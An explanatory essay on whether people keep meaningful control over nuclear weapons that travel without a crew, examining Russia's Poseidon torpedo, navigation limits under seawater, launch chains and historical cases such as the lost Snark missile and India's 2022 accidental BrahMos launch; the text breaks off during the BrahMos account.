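# Human control over nuclear-armed autonomous weapons that rely on AI and satellite navigation

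## Where people can control a nuclear weapon, from launch order to detonation

A nuclear weapon consists of a warhead and a delivery system, which may be a ballistic missile in a silo or submarine, a cruise missile, or a crewed aircraft. A few newer designs, of which Russia's Poseidon torpedo is the best known, would carry a warhead for hours or days with nobody aboard. A nuclear-armed autonomous system is a delivery system that has no crew and that travels and acts without further human input once someone has released it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) predicts that such systems will appeal most to states that doubt they could hit back after a first strike. It also warns that an enemy could hack these systems, or that people could lose control of them.

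People disagree about whether anyone controls such a weapon, partly because they are thinking of different moments in its use. These moments are easier to distinguish in an ordinary missile.

### From the order to the target

The United States has 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Delivery Systems*. Only the president can order their use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the senior officers who advise the president can overrule the order. If sensors indicate an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and military leaders, hears the options and chooses. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and some analysts think that leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide.

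Knight-Boyle (2025) describes how a launch order is carried out in *All the King's Weapons*. The president reads out a code from a plastic card to prove who is speaking, but this code does not unlock the weapons. A command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. They enter the plan number, which gives the missiles their targets (in peacetime the missiles are aimed at open ocean), unlock the missiles and, at the set time, turn their keys together. Five two-person crews serve each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them even if the other three refuse. The missiles could launch within two minutes of the order, and after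 that nobody can disarm them or call them back.

People make or pass on the order at every step of this chain. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, finds that in every known arrangement a human chain of command carries the order to the launchers, and no leader has a literal button that fires the engines.

The warhead has checks of its own. In Laboratory Equipment's *With Redesigned ‘Brains,’ W88 Nuclear Warhead Reaches Milestone*, Dolores Sanchez, a manager at Sandia National Laboratories, says that one assembly in the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles, checks for the correct code, the right signals from the surroundings and an authorised flight. Sandia Lab News describes a miniature device, then being developed by engineers at the same laboratory, that shows how a flight check can work. Light enters a locked chamber and bounces around without reaching a photocell.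 A mirror moves to send the light to the photocell only when a sensor registers the particular acceleration of a real flight. The photocell then charges the firing circuit. A warhead with such a device cannot go off in a storage bunker, even if someone enters the correct code.

People might have control at four points. The *launch decision* is an authorized person's choice to use the weapon. *Arming* covers every step that makes the inert warhead ready to explode. The *course* is the weapon's path after launch and anyone's power to change it. *Recall or disarming* is the chance to bring the weapon back or make it harmless while it is on its way.

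People alone decide whether to launch a Minuteman missile, but arming it depends on both people and a mechanism. After lift-off, no one can change its course or recall it. Submarine-launched missiles follow the same pattern. Four people take part, and the missiles are ready to launch about 15 minutes after the order. A bomber, by contrast, has a crew to steer it, and commanders can order it home.

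Autonomy did not create the loss of control after launch, which began with ballistic missiles decades ago. But a ballistic missile flies for half an hour at most, and its warhead mostly just falls once the engines stop. An uncrewed vehicle that travels for days has to keep navigating, and there is much more time for something to go wrong or for the people who sent it to change their minds.

### How a weapon finds its way

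*Inertial navigation* uses no outside signals. Accelerometers measure changes of speed, gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer adds them up from a known starting point. Small errors also add up: if an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount $b$, the computed position is off by $\frac{1}{2}bt^2$ after time $t$. If that error is one hundred-thousandth of gravity and the engines burn for three minutes, the position is wrong by less than two metres at burnout and the speed by about two centimetres per second. The speed error adds roughly 30 metres over the next half hour of coasting. An error of this size hardly matters for a nuclear warhead, which is one reason inertial guidance suits ballistic missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense lists the submarine-launched Trident II as inertially guided.

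The formula no longer holds over hours or days of travel near the Earth's surface, where slow drift in the gyroscopes causes most of the error. A good aircraft unit strays by about a nautical mile per hour. Naval units are far more accurate, but a vehicle that relies on inertial navigation alone for days will eventually need a position fix from an outside source.

*Satellite navigation* gives a position fix almost anywhere in the open air. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and the receiver uses the signal's delay to work out its distance from the satellite. The receiver needs four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns: three coordinates and the error of its own clock. In good conditions the position is accurate to within a few metres, and the error does not grow with time. But a timing error of one microsecond puts the distance off by 300 metres, and the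 signals are faint at the ground. They do not penetrate seawater to any useful depth. An enemy can also drown them out (jamming) or replace them with false ones (spoofing).

*Terrain matching* compares the ground with a stored map. A cruise missile measures the height of the land below it with radar, and its computer searches the map for a strip with the same pattern of heights. An underwater vehicle can do the same with sonar and a chart of the seabed. This works only if someone has surveyed the route well and the height of the ground varies. Over a plain or a flat seabed, many places look alike, and the computer may pick the wrong one.

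*Star navigation* uses a small telescope, a star catalogue and a clock. The directions of known stars give the vehicle's orientation and, combined with a reliable measurement of which way is down, its position. An error of one sixtieth of a degree in the downward direction shifts the position by about a nautical mile, and a clock error of one second shifts it by up to 460 metres. Clouds block the telescope's view at low altitude, and the telescope doesn't work underwater.

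Designers usually combine these methods, running inertial navigation continuously and correcting it with one of the others. Every outside correction limits drift but can also introduce errors through a fault or enemy interference. All four methods give the vehicle's position only to its onboard computer. The people who sent the vehicle need a working communications link to receive that position or to recall the vehicle.

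### Automation, autonomy and AI

None of this navigation requires artificial intelligence. People tend to confuse three terms, but a weapon can have any one of the properties they describe without the other two.

Automation means that a machine follows fixed rules. Horowitz and colleagues describe systems that follow if-then rules written by experts, such as those used in airline autopilots and nuclear power plants. These systems are often more reliable than people in predictable settings, but they often perform poorly in situations the experts did not foresee.

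Autonomy is about how long a machine acts without further input, whether a person is supervising it or is absent for a time. The US military defines an autonomous weapon more narrowly, as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) adopts this definition. A Minuteman missile in flight is autonomous in the broader sense because nobody steers it, but it falls outside the military definition because people chose its target before launch.

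AI today mostly means learned models, whose rules nobody writes. A training process adjusts a vast set of numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and the finished model applies those numbers to new inputs. This matters for control because, as Lin explains, an engineer can, at least in principle, follow a conventional program from input to output, but the numbers inside an advanced learned model generally make no sense to a human reader. Spotting a bad output therefore requires an independent way to check it.

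A bomber on autopilot is automated, but its crew can take over at any moment. A Trident missile in flight is autonomous in the broad sense and needs no learned model. Lin mentions that staff could use a learned model to plan a cruise missile's flight path before a war. If they then checked the plan themselves, they would be using AI without letting the model act on its own. The arguments about nuclear-armed autonomous systems are hardest when one vehicle combines these properties, operating alone for days and relying on a learned model to interpret its sensor data.

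### What counts as human control

The most common way to describe control is by a person's place in a decision "loop". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives the usual definitions. A person is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot engage a target until that person has selected and approved it. A person is *on the loop* if the weapon can engage a target without their approval but they can stop it. A person is *out of the loop* if they cannot select or approve targets, or stop the weapon.

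The scheme is useful, but it is not very informative unless one specifies which point of control it refers to. People are in the loop for the launch of a Minuteman missile but out of it a moment later. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports a related complaint from the American debate that "in the loop" suggests someone interacts with the weapon from launch to impact, which is close to impossible in practice. A person can also be in the loop without controlling anything, like an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

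That is why many people ask for *meaningful* human control and try to define what it requires. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Devitt quotes, requires that the person who decides has time to deliberate, has training and good information, and is accountable for the result. The International Committee of the Red Cross adds effective supervision and the ability to step in and switch the weapon off in time. A 2024 UN report on states' views, which Su and colleagues summarise, lists more requirements, including limits on the weapon's targets and on where and how long it operates, and the power to change its mission.

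Existing nuclear forces already give people little control at some stages. A president with less than ten minutes to decide barely has time to deliberate, and nobody can disable a Minuteman missile after launch. It would be odd to condemn an autonomous weapon for limits on human control that missiles have had for the last sixty years, unless its limits are more severe or of a new kind.

Devitt points out that people supervising slow weapons get bored and stop paying attention, because a vehicle crossing the deep ocean at a few knots gives them almost nothing to watch. The proposed remedy is an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would study the vehicle in speeded-up simulations, decide without time pressure what it may do, and take responsibility for that decision in the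 directive. Devitt leaves open whether such machines are predictable enough for this to work. A directive can also cover only what commanders thought of in advance. Responding to a ceasefire on the third day of a voyage would require either a clause that covered it or a communication link to the vehicle.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, derive two conditions for such control from the philosophy of free will. The first, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that if either had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. Their example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by reacting to the snow behind the wolves, and so would have misclassified a husky in snow.

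The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and its possible effects, and to understand that others may rightly hold them to account. The choice that makes someone responsible can come long before the harm. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive well at the moment of the crash but is still to blame because they chose to drink.

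A Minuteman passes the tracing test easily. It meets the tracking condition until launch, since the missile stays in its silo if the president decides against firing. After launch, on a strict reading, it fails, because a change in the president's reasons can no longer affect what the missile does. A defender could reply that the missile still does what the president's reasons supported when the order was given, and that this is enough. Whether control before launch is enough is also the central question in the debate over conventional autonomous weapons. Asaro wants a human decision close in time to each attack, while Roorda thinks a proper targeting procedure before release is sufficient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance in space and time, but they doubt that today's procedures will be enough for future weapons.

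Later work makes tracking harder to satisfy. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up a distinction between near reasons, such as the intention to brake now, and the more distant purposes they serve. A system can follow the near reasons perfectly and still fail the purposes behind them. For example, a missile that hits its target after a false warning of attack would carry out the order but defeat the point of having the weapon. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that people's reasons do not always favour a single action, so there is sometimes no one right response for a machine to track. Kozlovski also notes that the theory deliberately leaves open whether a responsible person must understand the system's inner logic or only its usual behaviour. If Lin is right, people can generally understand only the usual behaviour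 of an advanced learned model.

Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that states broadly agree on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions but share no clear definition of "in the loop", "on the loop", "human control" or "meaningful human control". Two governments can therefore make the same promise and build quite different weapons. Russia rejects the word "meaningful", and the United States, for conventional weapons, prefers to speak of human judgement. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association still found no agreed definitions or guidelines for the use of AI in nuclear operations.

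People disagree about whether a nuclear weapon that travels for hours or days without a crew can stay under meaningful human control, and whether it can keep working safely or recover after an attack or a fault. Some argue that using such weapons sacrifices both control and resilience, because enemies can hack them or feed them corrupted data and their software can fail. Others argue that good design can keep people in charge.

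## The Poseidon torpedo and the argument that it abandons human control

Mark Hagerott, a former US naval officer and nuclear engineer who later became chancellor of the North Dakota University System, is one of the critics. Hagerott's essay *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, written for the Dakota Digital Review after October 2023, is mostly about American forces, and Poseidon comes into it as a warning. The argument has five steps (the numbering is not Hagerott's):

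1. Armed forces prize speed. Since the 1970s and 80s American officers have followed the fighter pilot John Boyd, who taught that the side that observes, orients, decides and acts faster will win. To go faster they have handed human decisions and skills to computerised devices, which an enemy can hack.
2. A digital compromise can spread through a whole force, and a human betrayal can't. When Afghan soldiers turned their guns on the Americans beside them, the damage stayed local. Malicious code could turn an entire fleet of drones at once.
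3. Failures may be silent. With nobody on board, a machine can stop doing its job without its owners noticing.
4. A vehicle in a dangerous place may not recover from even a short failure. An office network goes down and comes back up, but a ship that has run onto rocks stays there.
5. Poseidon puts a nuclear weapon on a submerged drone that uses AI and satellite navigation. Hagerott thinks both technologies "abandon human control" and expose the weapon to hacking, to poisoned AI and to the AI's own mistakes.

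Hagerott concludes that Poseidon has lost human agency and a great deal of resilience. Hagerott proposes that people guide all nuclear forces, which includes keeping pilots in nuclear bombers. Missiles would have such a short range that a pilot or submarine captain would have to carry them most of the way to the target. However, Hagerott accepts automation where survival depends on speed, as in a ship's defence against incoming missiles.

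Most of this argument is a general view of military technology and could be true of many weapons. Only the last step is about Poseidon, and it depends on facts about the vehicle.

### Claims, estimates and unknowns

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo up to two metres across and 20 to 25 metres long. A normal heavy torpedo is about half a metre across. The outside world first saw Poseidon in November 2015, when Russian television filmed a page from a briefing book at a meeting with Vladimir Putin. According to *What is Russia's Poseidon nuclear drone* (Huet, 2022), the leaked project's stated purpose was to damage an enemy's coastal economy and leave wide areas too radioactive to use for long periods. Putin announced the weapon in March 2018.

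Covert Shores' *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, by a blogger who specialises in submarines, traces the project back about twenty years, to long before the leak. The best early clue was the Sarov, an experimental submarine that Russia launched around 2007 with a forward-facing hangar about 24 metres long. Russia had very little money for submarines then, so it is hard to see why it would have built this one except to test a giant torpedo.

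On 29 October 2025 Putin told wounded soldiers in a Moscow hospital that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before. He said a submarine had launched it with a booster engine, and the reactor had then started and driven it for "a certain period of time". TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) found no independent verification, though an observer had spotted six unidentified ships off Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago that Russia has often used for weapons tests. Moscow released no measurements, pictures or location, according to Army Recognition's *Russia Claims Successful Launch of Poseidon Nuclear Submarine Drone* (2025). Even if Putin's account is accurate, the test was about propulsion. Army Recognition lists what remains unproven in public, including the abilities that matter most for control: accuracy over an ocean crossing, command in the deep sea and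 navigation in shallow coastal water.

Russia has made similar announcements before. Natalucci (2019) reported in *Russia completes testing of ‘Poseidon’ thermonuclear torpedo* that Putin had declared underwater tests complete in February 2019. In 2023 the state news agency TASS reported that dummy vehicles had been launched and the first batch of torpedoes was finished.

The submarine Belgorod, which entered service in 2022, can carry Poseidon, and the Khabarovsk will be able to. The Khabarovsk, the first of a class built for the weapon, was due to join the navy in 2020 but left its building hall only in November 2025. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) cites Russian military bloggers who say it first put to sea on 17 August 2026; neither the shipyard nor Russian state media had announced the voyage. The boat must still finish its trials before the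 navy accepts it, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* (2026).

Russian officials have been careful about what they confirm. In July 2026 the navy's commander, Admiral Alexander Moiseyev, said that the fleet already had a carrier for Poseidon. ИноСМИ's *Россия достала козырь* (2026), a Russian state outlet's translation of an American magazine article, includes that remark, but its headline announces that the drone itself is on combat duty, which the admiral did not say. The same month Putin said the vehicle was in its final stage of preparation, as the Polish defence site Portal Obronny notes in *2M39 Posejdon*. Experts interviewed by the newspaper Izvestia expect the first Poseidons to be on patrol before 2030.

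Some observers outside Russia doubt that the weapon is finished. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) finds no confirmation that it is, and says nobody could test the complete system without risking an environmental disaster. Geopolitical Monitor's *Russia's Poseidon UUV* sees no evidence that the system exists, which seems too strong. A real programme with an unproven weapon fits the evidence better than a bluff, since Russia has built or rebuilt at least three submarines for Poseidon, and Lemmer's *Poseidon* (2022), a brief from the Hertie School in Berlin, reports that US intelligence had counted at least 11 trials.

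| Property | Russian officials and state media | Outside estimates | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | About 1% of the size of a submarine's (Putin, in ИноСМИ) | Liquid-metal cooling (TWZ) | Its power, and how long it ran in the 2025 test |
| Range | No limit that matters | At least 10,000 km (Huet), or practically unlimited (Lemmer) | Whether any vehicle has made a long voyage |
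| Depth | More than 1 km (TASS, in Portal Obronny) | Up to 1 km (Lemmer) | Depth reached in tests |
| Speed | 60–70 knots, or 110–130 km/h (TASS, in Portal Obronny) | From just over 50 knots (Huet) to 70 (Covert Shores) | Any measured speed |
| Warhead | 2 megatons (TASS), 100 megatons (a state television presenter) | Up to about 2 megatons (Huet) | The yield, and how the warhead arms |
| Steering and recall | "Being controlled", without detail | Perhaps possible (Huet), an open question (Lemmer) | The guidance method, and whether anyone can call it back |

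Early reports that Poseidon can travel at 100 knots look doubtful, because the power a vehicle needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed, and 100 knots would take about three times as much power as 70 knots. The claims of a 100-megaton warhead and a 500-metre radioactive tsunami come from Russian television, and the three experts Huet consulted rejected both. One of them, David Hambling, thinks a Poseidon exploding inside a harbour could destroy the surrounding city but probably not much beyond it.

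### Satellite signals don't reach it

Hagerott's picture of a submerged drone that steers by satellite runs into a problem of physics. Seawater conducts electricity, so it soaks up radio waves. For low frequencies, the strength of the wave drops to about 37% of its value over each stretch of

$$\delta \approx \frac{250}{\sqrt{f}}\ \text{metres},$$

where $f$ is the frequency in hertz. The formula isn't exact at the much higher frequencies of GPS or GLONASS, Russia's equivalent, but there the distance is only about a centimetre. A receiver a metre down gets nothing, let alone one at a depth of a kilometre.

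That leaves two moments when satellites could help. Before release, the carrier submarine can raise an antenna, fix its own position and pass it to the weapon. The crew know roughly where they are and can compare the fix with the boat's other instruments, which gives them a chance to catch a false signal. Near the end of the voyage, the torpedo could come up and take its own fix, but it would be off an enemy coast, where the enemy has a strong motive to jam or fake the signal.

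Geopolitical Monitor also notes that GLONASS doesn't work under water, and concludes that a 10,000-kilometre voyage is impossible to navigate. This doesn't follow, because missile submarines spend weeks submerged and must still know their position accurately enough to fire. American submarines use inertial navigation, corrected by a sonar that measures speed over the seabed and by maps of local gravity. It is difficult to fit a comparable system into a torpedo, and how much that matters depends on how fast the position error grows.

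At 130 km/h a voyage of 10,000 kilometres takes 77 hours, and at 110 km/h it takes 91. Engineers class as "marine grade" the much larger and costlier inertial units that ships and submarines carry, which drift by roughly a nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) a day, against one an hour for a good aircraft unit. Treating the drift as steady, which is a simplification, gives these errors on arrival:

| Inertial unit | After 77 hours | After 91 hours |
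|---|---|---|
| One nautical mile an hour | 143 km | 169 km |
| One nautical mile a day | 5.9 km | 7.0 km |

With an aircraft inertial unit, a Poseidon aimed at New York could end up as far away as Philadelphia. *Poseidon will go into battle, guided by the seabed*, a translated article from the Russian military site Military Review, puts the useful life of inertial guidance alone at about a day. The article is not a strong source, and its estimate looks pessimistic for the better kind of unit.

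The vehicle would probably make most of the trip well below its top speed to stay quiet, which would give its navigation error more time to grow. At 55 km/h the same voyage takes seven and a half days, and even a marine-grade unit would be about 14 kilometres off at the end.

### How close is close enough?

A ballistic missile aimed at a buried silo has to land within a few hundred metres of it. Poseidon needs less accuracy because its targets are larger. Gorbunov's Izvestia article *Под шум боя* (2026) describes them as area targets on an enemy's coast.

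In *Poseidon*, the blogger bmanalysis roughly estimates that the underwater shock wave from a two-megaton explosion would have a peak pressure of 10 megapascals at 5.5 kilometres, enough to severely damage ships, and one megapascal at about 42 kilometres, which could still breach a small hull. An error of six or seven kilometres would matter little against a fleet in open water, assuming the vehicle had the fleet's location.

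Cities are harder targets, because those distances apply to deep, open water with nothing in the way and are a poor guide to damage to buildings on land. If Hambling is right that the weapon has to explode in the harbour or very close to shore, a six-kilometre error is serious, since the vehicle might hit the bottom outside the harbour or explode behind a headland. The size of the warhead makes a good inertial unit adequate for the long ocean crossing, but the vehicle would still need help navigating the last few kilometres.

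Military Review proposes terrain matching with a chart of the seabed. This would not require charting the whole Atlantic. The Tomahawk cruise missile needs only surveyed patches of land seven or eight kilometres long and flies on inertial guidance between them. Suppose that Poseidon's patches were eight kilometres across and the vehicle had to come within four kilometres of the centre to find one. At 120 km/h, it could run on a marine-grade inertial unit for more than two days, or about 6,200 kilometres, between patches, so one patch in mid-ocean and another near the coast would be enough. With an aircraft unit, it would need a patch every 260 kilometres, or nearly 40 along the way.

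The site overstates how well the sonar would work. It cites sharp sonar pictures of sunken warships as proof of the method, but survey vehicles take such pictures slowly and from close to the wreck. The sonar on a torpedo doing 60 knots, several kilometres above the seabed, would pick up much less detail, and its pulses could reveal the torpedo's position. The site also argues that charts stay accurate because sediment in the middle of the Atlantic builds up by only two centimetres in a thousand years. Sediment builds up far faster near river mouths, where many of the ports that Poseidon would attack are located.

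Russia has not disclosed which navigation method Poseidon uses. But the torpedo can cross an ocean without satellites, and it must navigate without them for nearly the whole voyage.

### There is no public evidence of AI

There is also no public evidence that Poseidon's guidance uses AI. Hagerott cites two news articles to support the passage about Poseidon. One is by Huet, who mentions neither AI nor satellite navigation but does write that someone may be able to redirect the vehicle or abort its mission after launch, which would weaken Hagerott's case if true.

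The AI label also appears in the OECD's database of AI incidents. An automatically generated entry, *Russian State TV Threatens UK with AI-Enabled Poseidon Nuclear Drone* (2022), classes Poseidon as an AI system because it is an autonomous underwater vehicle. This equates autonomy with AI, a standard under which a 1940s torpedo that turned towards the sound of a ship's propellers would also count as AI.

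Poseidon probably wouldn't need AI to reach a fixed target on a coast, since a conventional program can follow a planned route. Covert Shores argues that people make too much of the "drone" side. On this reading, Poseidon is a very large torpedo that goes where its crew aimed it. The leaked drawing seems to show no buoyancy system, and the vehicle's speed and depth have no obvious use if its job is to creep around harbours.

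The Russian defence ministry said in 2018 that Poseidon could fight aircraft carrier groups, which move hundreds of kilometres in a day. Lemmer points out that the vehicle would then need either regular messages from headquarters or its own way of tracking the ships, such as listening for them. A designer might be tempted to use a learned model to tell a carrier from a tanker by sound through the vehicle's own noise. If Russia has built a version with such a model, Hagerott's worries about poisoned data and strange errors would apply to it. This is still a guess, and some analysts doubt that Poseidon can attack carrier groups at all.

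Because the programme is secret, Poseidon could have AI on board despite the lack of public evidence, but this is not an established fact.

### Can an order reach it?

The seawater that protects Poseidon from false satellite signals also keeps out orders to change course or turn back.

Navies reach submerged submarines with very low radio frequencies. At 20 kilohertz, the skin depth $\delta$ is less than two metres, so the submarine has to bring an antenna to within perhaps 20 metres of the surface. Russia also has an extremely low frequency station on the Kola peninsula that transmits at 82 hertz, where $\delta$ is about 28 metres. At a depth of 200 metres, this signal is about 1,300 times weaker than at the surface, but a sensitive receiver with a long trailing antenna can still detect it. At 1,000 metres, it is about $4\times10^{15}$ times weaker, which is too weak for any receiver to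 detect.

At its advertised depth, Poseidon can't receive radio orders. It would have to climb, slow down and trail an antenna. Even then, communication would be one-way, from shore to vehicle, and at the lowest frequencies a few coded letters take minutes to arrive. Headquarters would never learn whether the vehicle had received the order or carried it out. Crewed submarines already face some of these limits. Davis's *The Next Leap Forward* describes them as working far from home with very little two-way communication. But a captain on board can think about what an order means and notice that something is wrong.

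Sound travels much better under water than radio does. Low-frequency sound can cross an ocean, but it takes almost two hours to travel 10,000 kilometres, and every navy along the way can hear it. Osborn's *DARPA explores undersea GPS-like network* describes a system the Pentagon's research agency has worked on, in which buoys get their position from GPS and send it by sound to submerged drones. Such a system could suit friendly waters, but off the American coast Russia would have to plant and protect its own sound sources. Military Review dismisses seabed beacons because the enemy would find them. Relaying GPS would also expose the torpedo to false GPS signals, which otherwise could not reach it at depth.

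Recall would still be possible if the vehicle rose every 12 hours to check for messages. On a voyage of 77 to 91 hours, that would give six or seven chances to stop it, though each stop would take some time and carry some risk of detection. A more cautious design could require a new "go on" message at each stop and shut the vehicle down if none came. That would keep people in control for much of the voyage, but it would also let the enemy stop the weapon by destroying the transmitter. Russia is unlikely to accept that, because the weapon's whole purpose is to hit back after such an attack.

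Russian experts have given little detail about human control of Poseidon. Valery Polovinkin, the scientific director of the Krylov State Research Center, lists "being controlled" among the vehicle's abilities in www1.ru's *"Poseidon" Became a Symbol of Revolution in the Field of Underwater Drones* (2026), but doesn't explain by whom or how. The military analyst Dmitry Boltenkov is more specific. He says Poseidon can wait motionless in the ocean, start up as soon as it receives a signal and then carry out its mission, according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese adaptation of Izvestia's reporting.

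This fits older reports of a version that waits on the seabed, sometimes called Skif. One of Huet's experts saw an advantage in not having to risk a large, expensive Russian submarine to launch it. Lemmer mentions special ships that could place such a weapon and retrieve it.

If Boltenkov is right and Poseidon can wait in place for a signal, people could deploy it without yet deciding to use it. They could put off that decision for months, and could send a ship to retrieve the weapon if they changed their minds. Until the signal is sent, they would have better control than anyone has over a torpedo already on its way. Waiting in one spot needn't make its navigation less accurate either, since the navigation system can treat its speed as zero while it is at rest and start from the position where the ship left it.

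To receive orders, the vehicle must listen constantly, so an enemy could try to jam or fake the signals at any time. The weapon would have to tell a real order from a fake one with nobody aboard to check it. Radio can't reach it in very deep water, so it would need to move to shallower water or receive orders by cable or sound. No public information shows whether Russia has tried to solve these problems, or how.

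Hagerott links Poseidon to the "dead hand", the automatic retaliation system that people have long suspected Russia of having, and treats the drone as confirmation that it exists. But a dead hand automates the decision to launch, whereas an uncrewed torpedo only automates the journey. A seabed weapon would automate both if it started when signals from Moscow stopped. Boltenkov describes one that starts when it receives a signal, which leaves the decision with a person.

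### What survives without satellites or AI

Hagerott's history of the craze for speed doesn't explain Poseidon, which takes days to carry a warhead between continents, where a missile takes minutes. Lemmer notes that it could arrive after the nuclear exchange has ended. Russia wanted it to get around American missile defences. Nor did Poseidon replace a human crew, because it supplements ballistic missiles, which nobody steers.

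The claim that digital failures spread and human ones stay local is partly right. Russian media have spoken of 30 Poseidons on four submarines. They would presumably share software, so a hidden flaw or an act of sabotage at the factory could affect them all. But malicious code can't spread between vehicles that are a kilometre down and out of contact. Human failures can also spread through the chain of command. If a president believes a false warning and orders a launch, every crew that receives the order may act on it.

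Hagerott's own examples also show that having people present helps only if they check the machines against another source of information. Technicians were in the building at Natanz, the Iranian plant where the Stuxnet program wrecked uranium centrifuges. Hagerott believes they could have heard the centrifuges failing, but they were watching instrument readings that the attackers had falsified. The American minesweeper USS Guardian had a full crew when it ran aground, but they had trusted GPS and digital charts over their own eyes.

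Without AI on board, Poseidon is not vulnerable to poisoned training data or hallucinations, and without satellite navigation, it is not vulnerable to false position signals. Hackers could still compromise it, but mostly before launch, when technicians load the software and charts, or through any receiver it carries.

The point about silent failures is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on AI or satellite navigation. If an inertial unit drifts faster than it should, or the reactor fails halfway across the Atlantic, nobody will know, because there is no crew to notice and the vehicle probably has no way to report the fault. A ballistic missile can also fail without reporting it, but its flight is over within half an hour. A lost Poseidon might lie on the seabed for years with its reactor and warhead.

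An individual Poseidon has very little resilience, since nobody can repair or restart it after a fault. It may still make Russia's nuclear forces as a whole more resilient, because a weapon that is hard to find could survive a surprise attack on the missiles and bombers. Hagerott considers only the vehicle, but a Russian planner would care mainly about the forces and could accept a fragile vehicle to strengthen them.

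The criticism about human control is still valid in one respect, which is that people lose control of Poseidon's course and the ability to recall it for several days rather than half an hour. A receiver would let its owners stop it, but would also let an enemy try to impersonate them. Nobody could hack the vehicle on its way or call it back if it had no receiver.

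## Control after launch: the Snark, BrahMos and Burevestnik missiles

Seawater keeps orders from reaching Poseidon for most of its voyage, but radio travels easily through air, so a cruise missile's operators could in principle track it, correct its course and stop it at any point until it reaches its target. The United States tried this with its first long-range cruise missile, the Snark. On one flight in December 1956, the missile did not respond to any of the controllers' commands.

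### A Snark lost over South America

The Snark was a pilotless jet aircraft that weighed about 22 tonnes. The Air Force wanted it to carry a nuclear warhead 5,000 miles. An inertial unit tracked its position, and a star tracker, added later, corrected the drift. *SM-62 Snark*, a page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the missile's accuracy as a "circular error probable", the radius around the target within which half the missiles should land. With inertial guidance alone, the radius was 31.5 kilometres. The star tracker cut it to about 8 kilometres, which was accurate enough to hit a large city but not a bunker.

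This measure normally excludes missiles that never reach the target area, and many Snarks failed to reach it. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Northrop SM-62 Snark* reports 97 launches from Cape Canaveral through 1960, with enough mishaps that people joked about "Snark infested waters" off Florida.

*The Day They Lost the Snark* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) describes an Air Force test of the missile's inertial guidance on 5 December 1956. Three earlier missiles in the series had flown out over the islands, turned round and come back. This one was supposed to fly to Puerto Rico and return, but it drifted eight miles to the right for every hundred it flew. At that rate, it would have missed a target 5,000 miles away by 400 miles.

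The controllers saw the drift on radar and could either steer the missile by radio or blow it up. The steering commands had no effect, and neither did the destruct signal that a safety officer in the Bahamas sent next. Stations farther along the route then tried to destroy it in turn. At the last one, on St Lucia, four men reportedly marched around the console in a line, each hitting the destruct control as he passed. Fighters took off from Puerto Rico too late to catch the missile. Radar operators last saw it off Venezuela, heading for the Amazon.

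Nobody has established where the Snark came down. CSIS says a farmer found it in the Brazilian rainforest in 1983. J.P. Anderson, who wrote the magazine's account and had worked on the test range, is less sure. Another story puts the wreck in the state of Maranhão, 2,800 miles from the launch site, but Anderson estimates that the missile had fuel for only about 2,450 miles.

The Air Force found that the destruct signal failed because the voltage on the missile's main power line had dropped too low for the destruct system to switch to its emergency battery. People had a command link, soon knew that something was wrong, and had no doubt about what to do, but they had no control because the destruct system depended on the missile's own failing power supply. Later Snarks had a second power line. But anyone who relies on recalling a weapon faces the same general problem, because the fault that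 makes people want to stop it may also disable the means of stopping it.

### India's accidental launch in 2022

The Snark's controllers lost control after an intentional launch, but on 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit launched a BrahMos by accident during an exercise that inspectors were auditing. The BrahMos is a supersonic cruise missile that Pakistani officials describe as nuclear-capable. The unarmed missile crossed the border and crashed near Mian Channu in Pakistan, killing no one. Businessworld, an Indian magazine, estimates that it came down 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, while the Pakistani institute CASS gives 141. At nearly three times the speed of sound, the missile would cover either distance in two or three minutes.

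India's defence ministry first commented publicly on 11 March, blaming a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). CASS notes that this was two days after the flight, and only after Pakistan had protested.

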